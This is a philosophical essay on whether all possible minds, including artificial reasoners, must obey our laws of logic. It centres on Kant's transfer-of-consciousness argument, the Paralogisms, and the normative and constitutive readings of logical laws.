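# Whether every possible mind must share our laws of logic, from Kant to artificial reasoners

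## What it would be for a mind to have a different logic

The laws of logic are the most general principles of correct thinking and inference. Philosophers have long asked whether every possible mind must share them, or whether there could be a logical alien, a being that thinks by laws that contradict ours. *The Logical Alien*, Wannberg's review of a 2020 book of the same name, traces the question from a theological puzzle about how an all-powerful God is related to truths that seem to hold necessarily, through Descartes, Leibniz and Kant, to the German logician Gottlob Frege and to Ludwig Wittgenstein. Much of the recent discussion starts from a 1991 essay by the philosopher James Conant, which the 2020 book reprints with eight critical essays and about 700 pages of Conant's replies.

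Kant held that we must ascribe our own laws of thought to anything we represent as thinking, but that we cannot judge whether other thinking beings perceive things in space, as we do. Whether he was right to treat logic differently from spatial perception depends on what a law of logic is and what it would mean for a mind to have a different one.

### Three laws

The law of non-contradiction is that no statement is both true and false in the same sense and respect. If a caretaker reports that the back door is locked and also that it is not, at least one of the reports is wrong. The qualification matters because a door can be locked at noon and open at one, or locked to visitors and open to staff. Aristotle gives the classical statement in *The Most Certain Principle*, a passage of his *Metaphysics*, where he says that one thing cannot both have and lack an attribute at the same time and in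 the same respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) distinguishes this from his other versions, including one about assertions (opposite assertions are not true together) and one about belief (nobody can believe that the same thing is and is not). The version about belief is a claim about minds, and it could be false while the others hold, because people might believe contradictions and be wrong each time.

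The law of excluded middle is that at least one of a statement and its negation is true. For example, either the shop is open or it is not. Suber's *Non-Contradiction and Excluded Middle* summarizes non-contradiction as "not both" and excluded middle as "not neither". Excluded middle covers only a statement and its plain denial. "This dog is black all over" and "this dog is white all over" cannot both be true, but both are false if the dog is brown. One law can be doubted without the other. Aristotle worried about the statement that there will be a sea battle tomorrow. Some readers since Boethius have taken him to give up excluded middle for such statements about an open future, but nobody thinks he allowed that there both will and will not be a battle.

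Modus ponens is the rule that from "if P then Q" and "P", one may infer "Q". For example, if rain means that the match is off, and it is raining, one may infer that the match is off. The rule permits this inference but does not require it. Leech (2015), in *Logic and the Laws of Thought*, points out that someone who concludes from the same premises only that both are true has not violated modus ponens, but has used a different rule. Sometimes drawing the conclusion would even be foolish. Someone who can see the match being played should give up one of the premises instead.

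### Breaking a law, lacking it, following a contrary one

People often break laws of logic. Suppose someone believes that Ann is either at the museum or at the concert, and later, while distracted, comes to believe that she is at neither. If they see the conflict when a friend points it out, and revise one of their beliefs, the mistake doesn't suggest that they have a different logic.

A mind could lack a law without denying it. We can imagine a simple creature that never combines "if P then Q" with P, and so never concludes Q. It doesn't conclude not-Q either. But a mind can follow a law without being able to state it, as a child does who finds one pocket empty and immediately checks the other. A sophisticated thinker may also do without a law on purpose. Intuitionists, a school of mathematicians and logicians, decline to assume excluded middle, the law that every statement or its negation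 is true. Spinelli argues in *Sofia Miguens (Ed.): The Logical Alien*, another review of the 2020 book, that intuitionists show that the question about other logics has, in one sense, an easy "yes", since neither they nor their opponents suppose that the other side has stopped thinking. But both sides keep non-contradiction, and declining to assume excluded middle is much weaker than asserting that some statement is such that neither it nor its negation is true.

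A logical alien, a being with a contrary law of logic, treats as correct what we treat as incorrect. It might hold that certain doors should be described as both locked and not locked, and reprove its young for denying this. Or it might regularly infer, from "if it rains the match is off" and "it is raining", that the match is on. It must also mean roughly what we mean by "if" and "not", or we have only a problem of translation. As Conant remarks in a passage Wannberg quotes, noises that merely differ from ours no more disagree with them than do "the moos of two different cows". A logical alien must therefore be enough like us to contradict us. A single odd sentence is not enough to identify one, since a tired human could say the same thing.

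### What kind of law a law of logic is

MacFarlane reports in *Is Logic a Normative Discipline?* that Frege noticed two senses of "law". Moral and civil laws prescribe, while laws of nature describe. Philosophers have understood the laws of logic in both ways, and also as conditions for there being any thinking at all. These three views differ over the case of a being that looks into a box and sincerely asserts, "This box is empty and not empty." The being means "empty" in the same sense both times, not that the box is empty of tools and full of air.

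On the descriptive account, usually known as psychologism, the laws of logic describe how human minds (or minds of some other kind) happen to work. A being with a different logic has a mind that works differently from ours, much as its digestion might. Logical aliens are therefore possible, and finding one would be a discovery in natural history. But then nobody can say the being is wrong. If logic only records our habits, truth is reduced to what humans take to be true, and the being and its human critic differ without contradicting each other.

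On the normative view, the being has a belief that it ought not to have. The laws of logic set a standard that a thinker can fail to meet. The being is in error whether it slipped or followed a contrary law it learned at school, because a whole society that lived by such a law would also be in error. This seems to me close to the ordinary reaction, but it needs an account of where the "ought" comes from. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* explains, the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that logic concerns what follows from what and contains no instructions about what to believe. An author who has checked every claim in a long book reasonably believes each one, and also reasonably believes that the book contains a mistake. Those beliefs cannot all be true, yet dropping any of them seems unreasonable. This is evidence against a general duty to be consistent,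 but it is a much weaker defence of the being with the box, since the author never believes a single statement together with its denial.

On the constitutive view, conforming to the laws of logic is part of what makes something count as thought. In the strictest form of this view, a being that says the box is empty and not empty cannot be thinking that. Its words express some other thought, or none. It would then be wrong to describe the being as sincerely asserting the contradiction, because a sincere assertion expresses a belief, and the being has no such belief.

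Leech thinks this strict form is plainly false because people think illogically every day. Her better argument is about correction. Suppose someone makes a contradictory judgment, notices it and takes it back. If the original state was not a thought, the person had nothing to reject. One mental state may have replaced another, but that would be a causal event, not reasoning. A defender can apply the requirement to whole minds instead of single thoughts, and ask only that a thinker conform most of the time. This allows for everyday mistakes but leaves open how much conformity is enough.

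Leech prefers a milder form of the constitutive view, on which thinking requires only that the laws of logic apply to it, so that it can be judged right or wrong by them. The usual comparison is with games. A driver who runs a red light is still driving, but a person who pushes chess pieces about at random and ignores every objection is not playing chess. Someone who makes an illegal move and takes it back when told is still playing, if badly. The philosopher William Taschek, interpreting Frege, proposed a similar test for thinkers. They must be able to recognise logical mistakes, their own and other people's, when they are sincere and reflective, perhaps after some prompting.

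On this milder form, the being counts as a thinker who erred if it hesitates and withdraws its statement when someone asks whether a hand in the box would touch anything. If nothing it says could ever count as a mistake, it is not a thinker. This is the most plausible of the constitutive positions, since it leaves room for error. The hard case for it is a being that recognises mistakes and scolds others for them, but by a law contrary to ours. Such a being is plainly sensitive to some standard. The comparison with chess cannot settle whether that is enough for thought or whether the standard has to be ours, because chess is not the only game.

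### Other senses, other concepts, another logic

Much of what people describe as an alien mind does not involve a different logic. Bats find moths by echo. A rational bat might use echoes to learn, in a way no human could, that a closed box was hollow. It would then have different evidence about the same world, but no reason to conclude that the box was both hollow and not hollow.

A mind with other concepts is harder to understand. It might sort things so differently that nothing in its thought corresponds to "box" or "empty". *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) ties the contents of human thought to facts about us that could have been otherwise: we have perceptual faculties, follow particular objects through space and time, and trade information. A mind unlike ours in these ways might think about things we have no words for. Still, we can ask of any concept it has whether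 that concept could both apply and not apply to the same thing. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), on the senses in which people call artificial minds alien, describes a related case from science: coherent research directions that existing research communities would be unlikely to think of. It notes that once somebody has formulated such a hypothesis, human scientists can evaluate it like any other. The boundary between having different concepts and having a different logic is not perfectly clean, because "not" and "if" also express concepts. But a being with no concept of negation would lack the law of non-contradiction rather than have a contrary law.

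In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant distinguishes sensibility, the capacity to receive objects by being affected by them, from understanding, the capacity to think and judge with concepts. The forms of human sensibility are space and time. Knowledge needs both sensibility and understanding: "Thoughts without content are empty, intuitions without concepts are blind." (An intuition is a representation that puts a mind directly in touch with a particular thing.) A being that depends on sensibility for its objects and thinks about them through general concepts is a discursive thinker. General logic is the science of the rules of thinking about any subject, and in its pure form it borrows nothing from psychology. It supplies only a minimum condition of truth, since a consistent story may still be false. The categories, such as cause and substance, are the basic concepts by which the understanding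 thinks any object. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant* explains that he reaches them by taking the forms of judgment and reading them as forms of objects. The form "if this, then that" leads to the concept of cause. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant*, he treats sensibility as the particular way in which humans and other animals are receptive, while understanding and reason belong to humans or to all rational beings. Kant thinks logic belongs to every thinker, but his wording leaves its status unsettled, because he describes its rules as ones without which the understanding could not operate at all, and elsewhere as rules for how it ought to proceed.

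### What we cannot conceive and what cannot be

To say that we cannot conceive of something is to make a claim about us, not about what there could be. The shortest proof of some arithmetical truth may have more steps than there are protons in the visible universe. No human could work through that proof, but the truth would still follow from the axioms. We can also think about things that cannot exist. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, held that although nobody can see or picture a round square, we can wonder whether there are any and explain why there are none. So failing to imagine a mind with contrary laws does not by itself show that there is no such mind. If the constitutive view were true, such a mind would be impossible, because nothing would count as one.

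Conant draws a more radical conclusion. He contrasts empirical fiction, such as a story about a city on the Moon, with philosophical fiction, in which we only seem to grasp what the story describes. If the logical alien is a philosophical fiction, there is nothing definite whose possibility we could affirm or deny. Spinelli replies that this assumes that to grasp a thought one must grasp what the world would be like if it were true and what it would be like if it were false, an assumption Husserl rejected. The reply seems right as far as it goes, since mathematicians understand the supposition that there is a largest prime number well enough to refute it. But an interpreter would need to know what meeting a logical alien would be like, and that takes more than understanding a supposition well enough to refute it.

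### Common ground with machines

The computer scientist Jakub Pachocki, cited in *Xeno-Interpretability*, calls advanced artificial intelligence an "alien mind" because the process that produces it differs so much from biological cognition. His description concerns the system's origins and abilities, and leaves open whether it reasons by our laws of logic. Much of what people want to do with these systems depends on the answer. In an argument, speakers have to stand by the consequences of their assertions or retract them, so pointing out a contradiction achieves little with a system that has no disposition to retract anything. Interpretation is difficult for a different reason. According to *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), philosophers who imagine alien speakers either assume that the aliens share our basic architecture of beliefs, desires and reasons, or conclude with the American philosopher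 Donald Davidson that creatures too unlike us have no language. An interpreter who starts from either position could hardly discover a machine with a contrary logic, even if one existed. Checking a formal proof may require less common ground, because the checker compares each step with rules that humans have already accepted, however the machine produced it. Humans must still accept those rules and correctly understand the statement being proved.

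## Kant's argument that every thinker shares our laws of thought

Kant's argument starts from how we get the idea of a thinker. Each of us is directly aware only of our own thinking. Someone watching a chess player sees her reach for a bishop and draw back her hand, but does not see her consider the move and reject it. Kant concludes in the *Critique* that I can represent another being as thinking only by attributing my own self-consciousness to it. Thinking beings, as objects for me, are "nothing more than the transference of this consciousness of mine to other things" (A346/B404, meaning page 346 of the 1781 first edition and page 404 of the 1787 second edition).

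Kant combines this with the principle that we must ascribe to a thing every property without which we could not think of it. If I could think of chess players only as having two hands, I would have to ascribe two hands to every chess player I thought of. In fact I can think of a one-handed player, so I don't have to do this. Together, the two claims imply that I must ascribe a condition of my own thinking to everything that thinks, even though that condition looks like a fact about me. Kant admits that this must seem strange at first.

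### A warning about the soul

The passage belongs to an attack on rational psychology, the attempt by Descartes, Leibniz, Leibniz's followers and others to discover the nature of the soul by reasoning alone. The rational psychologist has a single premise, "I think", and adding even a feeling of pleasure would make the subject empirical. From this premise he infers that the soul is a substance, that it is simple (it has no parts), that it remains the same thing over time, and that it stands in a certain relation to objects in space. These doctrines mattered because a thing without parts cannot fall apart, so the soul might be immortal. Kant calls the arguments for them paralogisms, which are syllogisms with a fault in their form.

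In the first paralogism, the rational psychologist argues that I am a substance because in all my judgments I am the subject who judges, never a property of something else. Kant grants that everyone must regard himself as a substance in this thin sense. But the rational psychologist wanted to show that the self is a substance that lasts, and I cannot learn from the "I" that accompanies my thoughts whether I will outlive my body.

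In the second paralogism, the rational psychologist argues that a thinker has no parts. If ten people each have in mind one word of a line of verse, none of them is thinking the whole line, so it seems that a thought cannot be spread over many things. Kant replies that the concept of a thought does not rule out its being spread in this way. The parts of a body produce a single motion by moving together, and as far as we can tell from concepts alone, many substances acting together might produce a single thought. We cannot represent a thinker without representing a single "I", but this is because we have to put ourselves in its place, which Kant says happens in no other kind of investigation.

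Kant therefore accepts the transfer as an account of how we represent thinkers, but criticizes how rational psychologists use it. He presents the transfer as his own view, and calls it obvious when he returns to it in discussing the second paralogism. A few lines later he says that we have "no right" to turn the form of our self-consciousness into a condition of knowing objects, and so into a concept of thinking beings in general. He dropped this remark in 1787, when he rewrote most of the chapter, but kept the passage explaining the transfer.

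Proops (2010), in *Kant's First Paralogism*, traces errors of this family to a confusion between two kinds of necessity. Rational inquirers must keep looking for deeper explanations, which makes it very natural to suppose that a complete explanation must exist. That supposition treats a demand on the inquirer as a fact about the world. Proops cites lectures from the 1780s in which Kant applies the same distinction to his own 1763 proof of God's existence. Kant says that nobody can refute the proof, because his reason makes it necessary for him to accept a being that grounds everything possible. But he says it shows only that he must accept such a being, not that the being necessarily exists. This is an awkward precedent for anyone who argues from how we must represent thinkers to how thinkers must be.

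### Where logic comes in

Kant does not mention the laws of logic at A346/B404, and the properties he goes on to examine, such as substance and simplicity, are not laws of logic. To get an argument that all thinkers share our logic, we have to add his account of general logic at A52/B76. Bruno's *Logical and Moral Aliens within Us* begins from that account. Kant says there that general logic contains the absolutely necessary rules of thinking, "without which no use of the understanding takes place". He contrasts these with the special rules for thinking about a particular kind of object. For example, a geometer needs principles about figures that an accountant can ignore, but both need the law of non-contradiction.

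The transfer carries over to another being whatever belongs to my consciousness of myself as thinking, so it carries over the laws of logic only if they belong to that consciousness and don't merely operate in me unnoticed, as the laws of digestion do. Kant connects logic to self-consciousness in a note at B134, where he calls the unity of self-consciousness, or apperception, the highest point to which we must attach even the whole of logic. Nunez (2023), in *The Formality of Kant's Logic and Consciousness of Logical Laws*, explains apperception as a power of combining. When I judge that the kettle is hot, I bring two representations together in one consciousness, and this is what makes them both mine. Conceiving, judging and inferring are ways of combining, and general logic studies the laws by which we combine any materials. Smyth (2024), in *Reason's Self-Knowledge and Kant's Critical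 Methodology*, likewise holds that our knowledge of general logic rests on apperception, which gives insight into the form of thinking in general. If they are right, I cannot be conscious of myself as judging without some grasp of how judgments fit together, even if I could not state any of the rules.

This argument doesn't cover everything Kant attributes to the human understanding. Gomes, Moore and Stephenson, in *On the Necessity of the Categories*, distinguish general logic from the basic forms of judgment and the categories, both of which might vary between minds that depend on sensibility. They argue that neither Kant's texts nor the structure of his system settles whether all such minds must have our categories. They also ask whether Kant could be agnostic about logical aliens, but leave the question open. One could therefore accept that every thinker is subject to the law of non-contradiction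 and still doubt that every thinker has a concept of cause.

### The argument step by step

With the link in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. I must ascribe to a thing every property that is a condition of my thinking of it at all.
2. I can think of a being as thinking only by transferring my own self-consciousness to it.
3. So I must ascribe to every being I think of as thinking whatever conditions belong to my consciousness of myself as thinking.
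4. The laws of general logic are among those conditions.
5. So I must represent every thinking being as subject to the laws of general logic.
6. So every thinking being is subject to the laws of general logic.

The first two steps come from A346/B404, and the fourth from A52/B76 together with the note on apperception. The problem is the move from the fifth step, which is about how we must represent every thinker, to the sixth, which is about how every thinker is. Kant himself rejects this kind of inference when he discusses the soul. He argues that although I must represent a thinker as a single "I", it may, for all I know, be many things working together.

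Elsewhere Kant argues that we can know in advance that the objects of our outer senses are in space, because we know them only as they appear to us, and whatever appears to us must meet the conditions under which it can appear. But this argument doesn't help with other minds, because another being's thinking does not appear to my outer senses (as noted in the second step), and my inner experience is only of my own thinking.

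The claim that every thinker shares our laws of logic may still be easier to defend than the claims that the soul is a substance and that it is simple. To call the soul simple is to describe the thing that thinks, which might have parts we know nothing about. The laws of logic concern thoughts and the relations between them. Kant allows that the "I" has a logical unity, and denies only that this tells us what the underlying thing is like. So perhaps the logic of a being's thoughts has no hidden basis that could turn out to be different. This is a good reply if the being has thoughts in the same sense that we do, but someone who believes in logical aliens will ask how we know that it does.

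### Two ways to close the gap

One way to close the gap is to take the constitutive view, on which the rules of logic define thinking, just as having three sides defines a triangle. Kant comes close to this view in a 1790 polemic against Johann August Eberhard, a follower of Leibniz. He says that the principle of contradiction is valid for everything we can possibly think, whether or not it is an object of the senses. Whatever conflicts with the principle is "obviously nothing (not even a thought)", in the translation that Bruno quotes.

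In his reply to Eberhard, Kant treats logic as independent of the limits of our senses, as his argument requires. It is less clear that the reply rules out illogical thinkers, because Kant may be talking about what we think and not about the state of the person thinking it. Round squares are impossible, but it doesn't immediately follow that nobody can be muddled enough to take a thing to be both round and square. Kant's claim is also about what "we" can possibly think, so a sceptic can still ask who "we" includes.

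If the definition is right, the sixth step is true, but the argument no longer needs the transfer of consciousness. The step follows from the definition alone, just as it follows from the definition of a triangle that it has three sides. The definition also leaves open how we should understand a being that plans journeys, haggles over prices and teaches its young, all by rules that contradict ours. If we declined to call this thinking, we would still want to know what the being was doing instead, and how it differed from thinking in anything but name.

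Kant would deny that he was merely choosing how to use a word. He regards logic as the understanding's knowledge of itself, which we reach by reflecting on what thinking must involve. But this reflection begins with our own thinking, so it leaves open whether other beings must think by the same laws. In her 2018 book *Kant and the Science of Logic*, Huaping Lu-Adler argues that Kant needed a further proof that the rules of general logic are conditions of all thinking, similar to the one he gives for the categories, and that he never explicitly gave one. Nunez (2020), in a review of the same title, replies that no such proof is possible, because in logic we can investigate the laws of reason only by using reason.

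Nunez seems right that nobody could give the proof without already relying on our logic. This explains why Kant did not give it, but does not show that its conclusion is true. People who doubt that all minds share our logic must also use it to explain their doubts, but they need not assume that every other mind uses it, just as someone who speaks only French need not assume that everybody speaks French.

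The other way to close the gap is to narrow the conclusion by taking "thinking being" to mean only a being that we can represent as thinking. The fifth and sixth steps then mean nearly the same thing, and the inference is safe. But this leaves open whether our laws of thought would hold for any thinkers that we cannot represent as thinking.

This fits the Paralogisms better than the definition does, because it respects Kant's warning against turning the form of our own consciousness into a concept of thinking beings in general. It also helps an interpreter, since she will represent anything she can recognise as a thinker as subject to her own logic. But it does not show that every possible mind shares our logic. If there were beings whose mental lives followed contrary laws, we could not represent them as thinkers, and nothing more about them would follow from the argument. Kant also says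 that we cannot judge whether other thinking beings perceive in space, but we do have a general idea of sensibility that does not mention space. If the fourth step is right, we have no comparable idea of thinking that leaves out the laws of logic.

### Error as a diagonal

Kant needs to explain how anyone can reason badly if no use of the understanding takes place without the rules of logic. He treats this as part of a wider problem about error. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he argues that the senses do not err because they do not judge. An oar half under water looks bent, but nobody is mistaken until they judge that it is bent. The understanding on its own would not err either, because no natural force departs from its own laws by itself. Since Kant recognises no source of knowledge besides these two, he concludes that error arises when sensibility influences the understanding without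 our noticing.

Kant compares a mistaken judgment to the path of a body under two forces. If one person pushes a puck north while another pushes it east, it travels along a diagonal, and we can work out from the diagonal what each push contributed. Similarly, a father who is anxiously waiting for his son hears a car door and judges that his son is home. His understanding alone might have judged only that a car had stopped nearby. To find the source of the error, Kant says, we have to separate what the understanding contributed from what sensibility contributed. He adds that sensibility is not always a bad influence. The same capacity gives us real knowledge when it supplies the understanding with objects to think about.

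Kant's image is helpful, but it does not explain why the diagonal counts as an error. In mechanics, a diagonal path obeys the laws of motion as fully as any other. We can call it a deviation only if we have already decided that the judgment should have followed the understanding alone. Kant thus relies on a standard for how we should judge, even though he describes judgment in terms of forces. This is why people who disagree about his view of logic can all cite the same page in support.

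Kant explains formal fallacies separately and more briefly. He says they come entirely from inattention to the logical rule, and that the illusion disappears as soon as we attend to the case. But the illusions of metaphysics persist even after we have exposed them, just as the rising moon still looks larger to an astronomer who knows that it isn't. Bruno thinks Kant was far more interested in this second kind of error. Metaphysicians who claim to know things beyond all possible experience misuse concepts such as substance, but they need not contradict themselves, and we can understand perfectly well what they are trying to do. Bruno calls such a person a different sort of alien, one who rejects the conditions of human knowledge but keeps to general logic, and says we are all naturally inclined to become one.

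### One fallacy under three readings

Suppose a man turns on the tap on a January morning, knowing that if the pipes are frozen, no water will come out. No water comes out, so he concludes that the pipes are frozen. In fact, the water company has closed the main for repairs. He reasoned as if only frozen pipes could stop the water, a mistake logicians call affirming the consequent.

Tolley (2006), in *Kant on the Nature of Logical Laws*, defends a constitutive reading, on which someone who seems to infer illogically has not made an inference at all. He argues that a law is a norm only if its subjects can both keep it and break it, remain the same kind of thing when they break it, and are bound by it whether or not anyone keeps it. Traffic law meets these conditions, because speeding drivers are still drivers. The laws of geology are not norms for stones, because a thing that did not fit them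 would not be a stone. In Kant's ethics, the moral law is a norm for human beings, whose inclinations can lead them astray, but not for a holy will, which could not act against it. Tolley argues that the understanding likewise could not act against the laws of general logic, because general logic considers it in isolation, and so these laws are not norms for it.

Tolley's evidence includes A52/B76, the reply to Eberhard, and a lecture in which Kant told his students to think in logic as if they had no will at all. He also relies on an essay of 1762, in which Kant discusses arguments like this one: no fish are mammals, all whales are mammals, so no whales are fish. Kant held that these sentences yield an inference only if we silently add that no mammals are fish. Tolley reasons that if a respectable argument is not yet an inference as it stands, a fallacy certainly isn't one. This seems too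 quick, because in the passage Tolley quotes, Kant says what we must think if a valid inference is to be present, which leaves open whether there are invalid inferences.

On Tolley's reading, the man at the tap had three good thoughts in a row, perhaps carried from one to the next by habit, and then mistook the series for an inference. His mistake is a false judgment about his own thinking, and that judgment obeys the laws of logic like any other. This matches Kant's description of fallacies as imitations of the form of reason. It also gives Tolley a reply to Leech, who argued that people who correct their reasoning must have had something to correct. Tolley can say that the man takes back his judgment that he had made an inference. But most people who reason badly are not making judgments about inferences. A seven-year-old could reason as badly as the man did, deciding that the pipes were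 frozen without having any view about whether she was making an inference.

Boyle (2019), in *Kant on Logic and the Laws of the Understanding*, gives a constitutive reading, following Conant in holding that general logic gives the form of coherent thought. A violation of its laws, in words that Bruno quotes, "represents no intelligible possibility whatsoever". Where Tolley distinguishes thoughts from things that only seem to be thoughts, Boyle stresses that we have no conception of what a real violation would be. In the tap example, this seems to mean that we cannot make sense of the man drawing his conclusion from his premises. That is plausible if he says that the tap is both running and not running. It is harder to accept for his conclusion about the frozen pipes, since we can see exactly how he reached it and might well have done the same.

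The normative readings describe the case more simply, as one in which the man made an inference he ought not to have made. Béatrice Longuenesse and John MacFarlane read Kant this way, and Tolley acknowledges that most interpreters agree with them. They can cite the handbook that Benjamin Jäsche prepared from Kant's lecture materials and published in 1800, according to which logic concerns how we ought to think, not how we do think. MacFarlane adds that Kant also calls the moral law necessary, although people break it, so logical laws could be necessary in the same sense. Tolley objects that this assumes what MacFarlane needs to show, since even in ethics there is another kind of necessity, the kind that governs a holy will. Kant's use of the word "necessary" therefore does not settle the dispute. But A52/B76 favours Tolley, because Kant says there that no use of the understanding takes place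 without these rules, and he would hardly say that no action takes place without obedience to the moral law.

Jäsche's handbook is imperfect evidence, since he assembled it from notes Kant made over some forty years, and nothing shows that Kant checked the result. Tolley concedes, however, that similar sentences appear in transcripts of Kant's lectures and in Kant's own notes, though he knows of none in the works Kant prepared for publication. He prefers to explain these sentences by saying that morality requires us to think, because we cannot form intentions without thinking, and that logic identifies which mental states count as thinking. He admits that this would give us a duty to think rather than be in some other mental state, whereas Jäsche's words suggest that we can think in a way we ought not to. Nunez's 2021 reply to MacFarlane gives defenders of a constitutive reading some further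 help. Nunez argues that Kant treats logic as normative in two ways, as a canon (a body of rules for using the understanding correctly) and as a propaedeutic (a preparation for other study), and that MacFarlane conflates the two.

Tolley's point about the will does not show that logic lacks standards either, because a standard does not have to be a command that someone could choose to disobey. A watch has no will, but it falls short of a standard if it loses ten minutes a day.

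If the normative reading is right, the sixth step of the argument means only that every thinker ought to obey the laws of logic. This explains how the man at the tap went wrong, and it lets us fault logical aliens for breaking those laws, but it gives us no reason to think such aliens are impossible.

*Logical Mistakes, Logical Aliens, and the Laws of Kant's Pure General Logic* (Nunez 2019) tries to allow for logical mistakes while excluding logical aliens. For Nunez, the laws of logic are norms that people do violate, but a violation is a confusion, not an alternative form of coherent thought. In Bruno's summary, Nunez regards a logical mistake as a real exercise of the understanding but not a genuine thought. Someone who makes such a mistake is therefore using their understanding badly, not merely misdescribing what they are doing. A logical alien's fallacies would have to form a coherent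 way of thinking with its own standards, and Nunez denies that confusions can do this.

This reading fits the diagonal in Kant's analogy better than the others do. The understanding is one of the two forces that produce the mistake, but it would not have produced the mistake alone. The reading also explains why fallacies disappear when we attend to them. Once somebody mentions the water company, the man sees that he had no reason to blame the frost, and he does not feel that he has switched to a different system of reasoning.

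It is less clear what Nunez can say about a whole village that reasons like the man at the tap. The elders teach that a dry tap means frozen pipes, and they scold any child who wonders about the water main. They agree that other things can stop the water, but they draw the conclusion anyway, even in July. Nunez would have to call the whole practice a confusion. But the villagers do not give up the inference when we point out the main, so we cannot rely on the test that worked for the man at the tap. To call the villagers confused, we have to say that the laws they break are the laws of all thinking, and not only of ours, which the argument from the transfer of consciousness was supposed to establish.

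## Beings and machines that do not perceive in space

Kant was more cautious about how other beings perceive than about how they think. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he says that we cannot judge whether the conditions that limit our own perception also bind other thinking beings (A27/B43). He allows that perhaps all finite beings must perceive in space and time as we do, "though we cannot decide this" (B72, quoted by Gomes and colleagues).

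Kant says only that we cannot rule out minds that do not perceive in space, which is not to say that there could be such minds. Similarly, a mathematician who cannot tell whether an equation has a solution has not claimed that it could have one, because if it has none, it never could have. Gomes and colleagues also ask what sort of possibility Kant has in mind. He cannot just mean freedom from contradiction, because we can tell that the idea of perceiving without space contains none. He cannot mean agreement with our own way of perceiving either, because ours is spatial. They conclude that he means real possibility, which takes more than consistency, since even a being that could not exist can have a consistent description.

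A mind that did not perceive in space would be much stranger than a bat, which can still locate a moth a metre away to its left. Kant treats colours and tastes as effects that depend on the perceiver's sense organs, and people can disagree about how a wine tastes while agreeing about where the glass is. He thinks space is more basic, because we need it to represent anything as outside us, or two things as being in different places. We can describe, but not picture, a being that is affected by things without representing them as near, far, above or behind.

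B72 also covers time, but a being that did not perceive in time would still be bound by the law of non-contradiction. At A152/B191, Kant objects to putting the words "at the same time" into the law, because he thinks a law of logic should not depend on time. He does say that a thing can have contradictory properties only in time, one after the other, as when a lamp is on and later off. A being that did not perceive in time could not reconcile the two reports about the lamp by saying that one came first, and it still could not accept both.

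### What is left when we take the rules away

Even if we must ascribe the conditions of our own thinking to every thinker, we need not ascribe the conditions of our own perceiving to every perceiver. The concept of sensibility includes being affected by objects but does not include space. We can therefore conceive of a being that is affected by objects but does not perceive them in space, just as we can conceive of a window that lets in light but has no glass.

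It is harder to do the same with thinking. Kant describes the understanding as a capacity to bring different representations under a common one, as when we bring a lime and a lawn under the concept "green". If a being put the lime under "green" without thereby excluding it from the things that are not green, it is hard to see what it would have done. Without some rule of exclusion, sorting things is no different from leaving them unsorted, and nothing recognisable as thinking remains.

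This is a good argument for something like the law of non-contradiction, but it doesn't show that every thinker must have all the forms of judgment that Kant finds in us. He lists twelve, including judgments about all things of a kind, judgments about some, and judgments of the forms "if this, then that" and "either this or that". A being might sort limes and lawns without judging that if the lawn is brown, it needs water. The bare idea of ordering things under concepts seems to allow for such a being, just as the bare idea of being affected by things allows for one that doesn't perceive in space.

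Kant says at B145–6 that we can give no further reason "why we have precisely these and no other functions for judgment", just as we can give none for why we perceive only in space and time. If the lack of a reason makes us agnostic about other ways of perceiving, it ought to make us agnostic about other ways of judging too.

This conclusion does not quite follow from the passage. We may be unable to give a further reason why nothing is red and green all over, and still be sure that this holds for every surface. Similarly, Gomes and colleagues suggest that there may be no further reason why human beings perceive in space, or why all discursive thinkers (those who depend on the senses for their objects) judge as they do. Kant would then be right to restrict his claim about space to humans, but would not have to restrict his claim about judgment. The passage also comes after Kant has derived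 a good deal from the nature of the understanding, so by a "further" reason he may mean one beyond those he has just given.

Even if the forms of judgment vary, a being with no judgments of the form "if this, then that" would simply lack modus ponens, not follow a contrary rule. The being in B145–6 would be a logical alien only if it had the same form of judgment and drew the opposite conclusions from it, and Kant says nothing to suggest this.

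### Three positions on the categories

Kant thinks that our basic concepts, the categories, correspond to our forms of judgment. Gomes and colleagues distinguish three views about whether discursive thinkers could have different categories. Contingency is the view that we can know such thinkers are possible, Necessity that we can know they are impossible, and Undecidability that we cannot know either way. Kant says that we also cannot know whether thinkers who do not perceive in space are possible.

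They quickly set Contingency aside. Some of its supporters seem to have adopted it because they thought Kant had said that other ways of perceiving are possible, and they wanted to treat thinking the same way. Since Kant never said this, treating the two alike supports Undecidability instead. It would also be odd if we knew more about whether minds with other concepts are really possible than about whether minds with other senses are.

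Kant's texts do not settle which of the remaining two, Necessity or Undecidability, is right, because defenders of each can reinterpret the passages that seem to count against it. In the *Prolegomena*, Kant says it would be absurd to treat our discursive understanding as "the archetype of every possible understanding". This seems to reject Necessity, but he may only be leaving room for minds that are not discursive, such as God's. In the *Critique*, he says that the categories extend to all objects of sensible perception, whether or not the perception is like ours. This seems to support Necessity, but it may mean only that we could think about all such objects with our categories. Other beings might think about the same objects with theirs, just as one person measures a room in feet and another in metres.

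Gomes and colleagues find a similar standoff in Kant's system. Defenders of Necessity have to explain how we could know that other categories are impossible. If this knowledge is analytic, or drawn from concepts alone, then the concept of a discursive thinker must contain exactly our categories. That is a lot to find in one concept, especially as the most original parts of Kant's list go well beyond traditional logic. If the knowledge is synthetic, or adds to the concept, they must explain where it comes from. Kant's usual explanation appeals to space and time, which for all we know are peculiar to humans. Stephen Engstrom argues instead from our need to transfer our own consciousness to other thinkers. Gomes and colleagues reply that our failure to represent something shows that it is impossible only if the failure comes from a contradiction in the concept.

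Defenders of Undecidability agree that every discursive thinker must combine its representations in a single consciousness, so they must explain how we can know this about all such thinkers while knowing nothing about their particular categories. One explanation draws on Béatrice Longuenesse, who holds that space and time help to determine what the categories are. A being that perceived without space might therefore have a different concept of cause. But this would not explain how its forms of judgment could vary, because Longuenesse does not hold that space and time determine those.

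Kant may have meant to be neutral between Necessity and Undecidability. Gomes and colleagues argue that he could be, but that he could not consistently claim to know that nobody can settle which is true. They attribute to him the principle that whenever we can know something in philosophy, we can also know that we can. Suppose that Kant knew this principle, and also knew that nobody can settle the question. If Necessity were true, we could know that there cannot be other categories. By the principle, we could then know that such knowledge is possible, and so know that Necessity is true. But that would settle the question, which we have supposed nobody can do. Kant could therefore infer that Necessity is false and Undecidability is true, which contradicts the supposition that nobody can settle the question.

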